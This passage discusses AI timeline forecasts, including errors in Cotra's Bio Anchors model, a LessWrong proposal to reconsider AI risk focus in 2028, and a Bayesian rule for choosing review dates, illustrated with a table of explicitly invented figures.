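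Cotra started from the computing power used to train the largest AI models of the time. She then made several guesses about how much AGI would need, most of them based on biology, such as the computing power of a human brain, and took a weighted average. She also estimated how fast "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by how efficiently AI programs use it) would grow. These numbers gave her the date when the supply would reach the requirement.

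In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post-mortem on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander mainly blames one assumption. Cotra expected better algorithms to make computing power about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller underestimates, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance to cross as about twelve orders of magnitude, a trillionfold increase. At 3.6-fold a year that takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold about 12. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives growth of about 8.3-fold and a wait of 13 years, so nearly all of the difference comes from that one number. (The real model is more complicated, which is why its dates differ from these.)

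Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She chose a slower rate, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a kind of AI that nobody has built. That made the error worse, but even 68% would have been far too low. Later research found that algorithms improve at very different speeds on different tasks, and matching an old image program was an easy task where most of the gains had already been made.

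Many critics attacked the biological guesses, some of which were very strange. One guess was based on all the computation in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history. But the high and low guesses cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the model's dates. It would have been more useful to vary each assumption, see which one moved the date most, and study that one. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model for giving fixed values to important variables that should have had ranges. The model gave early dates less than a 10% chance, and using ranges would probably have raised it.

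Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy and supported the forecast, had already warned on his blog, Cold Takes, that the model wasn't "pinpointing" the most likely year and that AI could come much sooner. That is a fair reply to anyone who quotes 2050 as a promise, but it doesn't justify the low probability that the model gave to early dates.

An honest mistake explains Cotra's figure well enough, because she knew of only two systematic studies of algorithmic progress and neither supported anything close to 200%. Nobody can rule out the less flattering explanation that a date of 2030 would have sounded absurd in 2020, and that she would have adjusted some other number to avoid it.

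Tom Davidson's later version of the model had given 2043. In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates into it, and the date became 2030. Alexander counts this in favour of such models, since correcting one or two numbers would have produced a very good forecast. That is a little generous, because 2030 hasn't arrived and the corrected date has so far matched only current opinion. His sounder lesson is that people who dismissed the forecast as uncertain mostly concluded that they needn't worry about AI yet, when the uncertainty could just as easily have meant that AI would come sooner.

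In 2022, Lifland learned in the same way on a smaller scale when he moved his median from around 2060 to about 2050 after the MATH and MMLU results. He couldn't tell from the scores alone whether AI in general was advancing faster than he had thought or these tests were easier than they looked. If the first explanation would have moved his median to 2040, say, and the second would have left it at 2060, someone who found both plausible should have ended up in between. He now expects AI to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, so the revision was in the right direction but looks much too small.

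### The proposal to reconsider in 2028

People can more easily explain away a miss if they never said what would change their minds. *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested a remedy in a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed AI risk for many years. If 2028 comes and the situation feels basically the same, the post proposed, the community should "pause and seriously reconsider the focus on doom". It compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level.

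The author accepted that AI could be dangerous, but suspected that some of the fear came from old emotional pain, which would make the situation seem ever more dire whatever happened. The author also thought that two decades of frightening people into action had caused burnout and dishonesty, with unclear benefits. Without a date agreed in advance, people in 2028 would say that timelines were a little longer than they had thought and that AGI was still imminent.

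Several commenters objected to the year. One thought that most people with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and that 2028 would be too early to test about 80% of the predictions people had registered. Another had a median of 2030 to 2032 and said that a quiet 2028 would feel like having only a few years left. Even Kokotajlo, in the same discussion, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 50%.

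The author could fairly answer that the public had heard other dates. AI 2027 had its own website and a video, while forecasts for the 2030s got far less attention. One commenter suggested that if 2028 looks much like 2025, people should stop trusting whatever process brings the most dramatic forecasts to their attention. That is a good use for the date, because it tests which forecasts get attention and leaves open whether AI is dangerous.

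If little has changed by 2028, that would also be evidence mainly about timing. Another commenter pointed out that people would know little more about how dangerous superintelligence would be. One participant thought the proposal had the order backwards, and that people should take it easier now and work hardest as the danger gets close.

"Feels basically like it does today" is also a poor resolution criterion, as the author partly admitted. By the end of 2026, AI had solved famous mathematics problems that it couldn't solve in 2025, while the wider economy had changed much less. Two honest people could therefore disagree about whether the condition still holds.

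Abandoning a forecast after several years without visible progress can also be a mistake. In the mid-2000s, one commenter predicted that superintelligence would come between 2035 and 2045. By 2018 the commenter had abandoned this forecast because nothing like ChatGPT existed, although the forecast didn't require such a system by then. The commenter returned to it when such systems appeared a few years later.

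### Choosing a date where the views disagree

Suppose one view gives an event a probability S of having happened by the review date, and a slower view gives it L. If the event hasn't happened by then, the evidence favours the slower view by:

> (1 − L) / (1 − S)

When S and L are equal, this ratio is 1, and the review gives no reason to favour either view. The table uses invented figures for a short view with a median at the start of 2032 and a long view with only a 20% chance of AGI by the start of 2037. The last column is for someone who initially thought the two views equally likely to be right.

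| Start of | Short view: chance by then | Long view: chance by then | Evidence for the long view if no AGI | Remaining belief in the short view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 3% | 1.1 to 1 | 48% |
| 2030 | 30% | 6% | 1.3 to 1 | 43% |
| 2032 | 50% | 10% | 1.8 to 1 | 36% |
| 2034 | 65% | 14% | 2.5 to 1 | 29% |
| 2037 | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 | 20% |

A review in 2028 would change this person's belief by two percentage points, too little to justify changing a career or a budget. By 2037 the evidence would be strong, but they might have spent a decade on the wrong plan. The best date for a review is the earliest one on which the result could change what they do. A funder who would move money to slower projects once their belief in the short view fell below a third should hold the review in about 2033.

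Commenters on the 2028 proposal reached similar dates by different reasoning. One expected growth in computing power to slow sharply by around 2030, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending, and expected progress in algorithms to slow with it. If AI hasn't transformed the world a few years after that, the case that it soon will becomes much weaker. The commenter suggested 2032 or 2034 as reasonable dates, but wasn't very confident that a fixed date was useful.

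The rule also explains why some missed dates should change very little. Greenblatt gave Anthropic's early-2027 date for powerful AI a 6% chance, yet he wrote for Redwood Research that AI at least that capable was more likely than not within ten years. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2033 and someone who expects it in 2060 would both have predicted that the 2027 date would be missed, so the miss can't help anyone choose between their forecasts.

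People who don't want to wait until 2033 can look for an earlier test that would distinguish the views. One commenter proposed watching whether companies commit by 2027 or 2028 to building training systems that draw five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. If they don't, growth in computing power is probably slowing early, and people who expect short timelines could start revising their forecasts then.

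If two people both expect AGI in 2032 but disagree about whether it will be dangerous, its arrival date can't settle their disagreement, so they need other evidence. One commenter would be more optimistic if the first superintelligent systems looked likely to need enormous, tightly connected computers, since few copies could then run at once and people would have more time to adapt. Another encouraging sign would be algorithmic progress slowing even while AI wrote much of the code, because AI would then be less likely to improve itself very quickly.

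The post's author also wanted to test whether emotional distress was driving the predictions. If it was, the author suggested, forecasters should keep finding that AI takes longer than they expected, though this would be a slow and noisy test. An honest forecaster's median also moves later whenever a year passes without the event, so only delays beyond that would suggest a bias. The AI 2027 forecasts have since moved later and then earlier again, which doesn't fit a pattern of fearful forecasters always postponing the date.

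Some events should prompt a review before the next scheduled one. On the table's figures, AGI before 2032 would favour the short view by 5 to 1 (50% against 10%). Sceptics should therefore write down which events would make them reconsider, and review their predictions when one happens.
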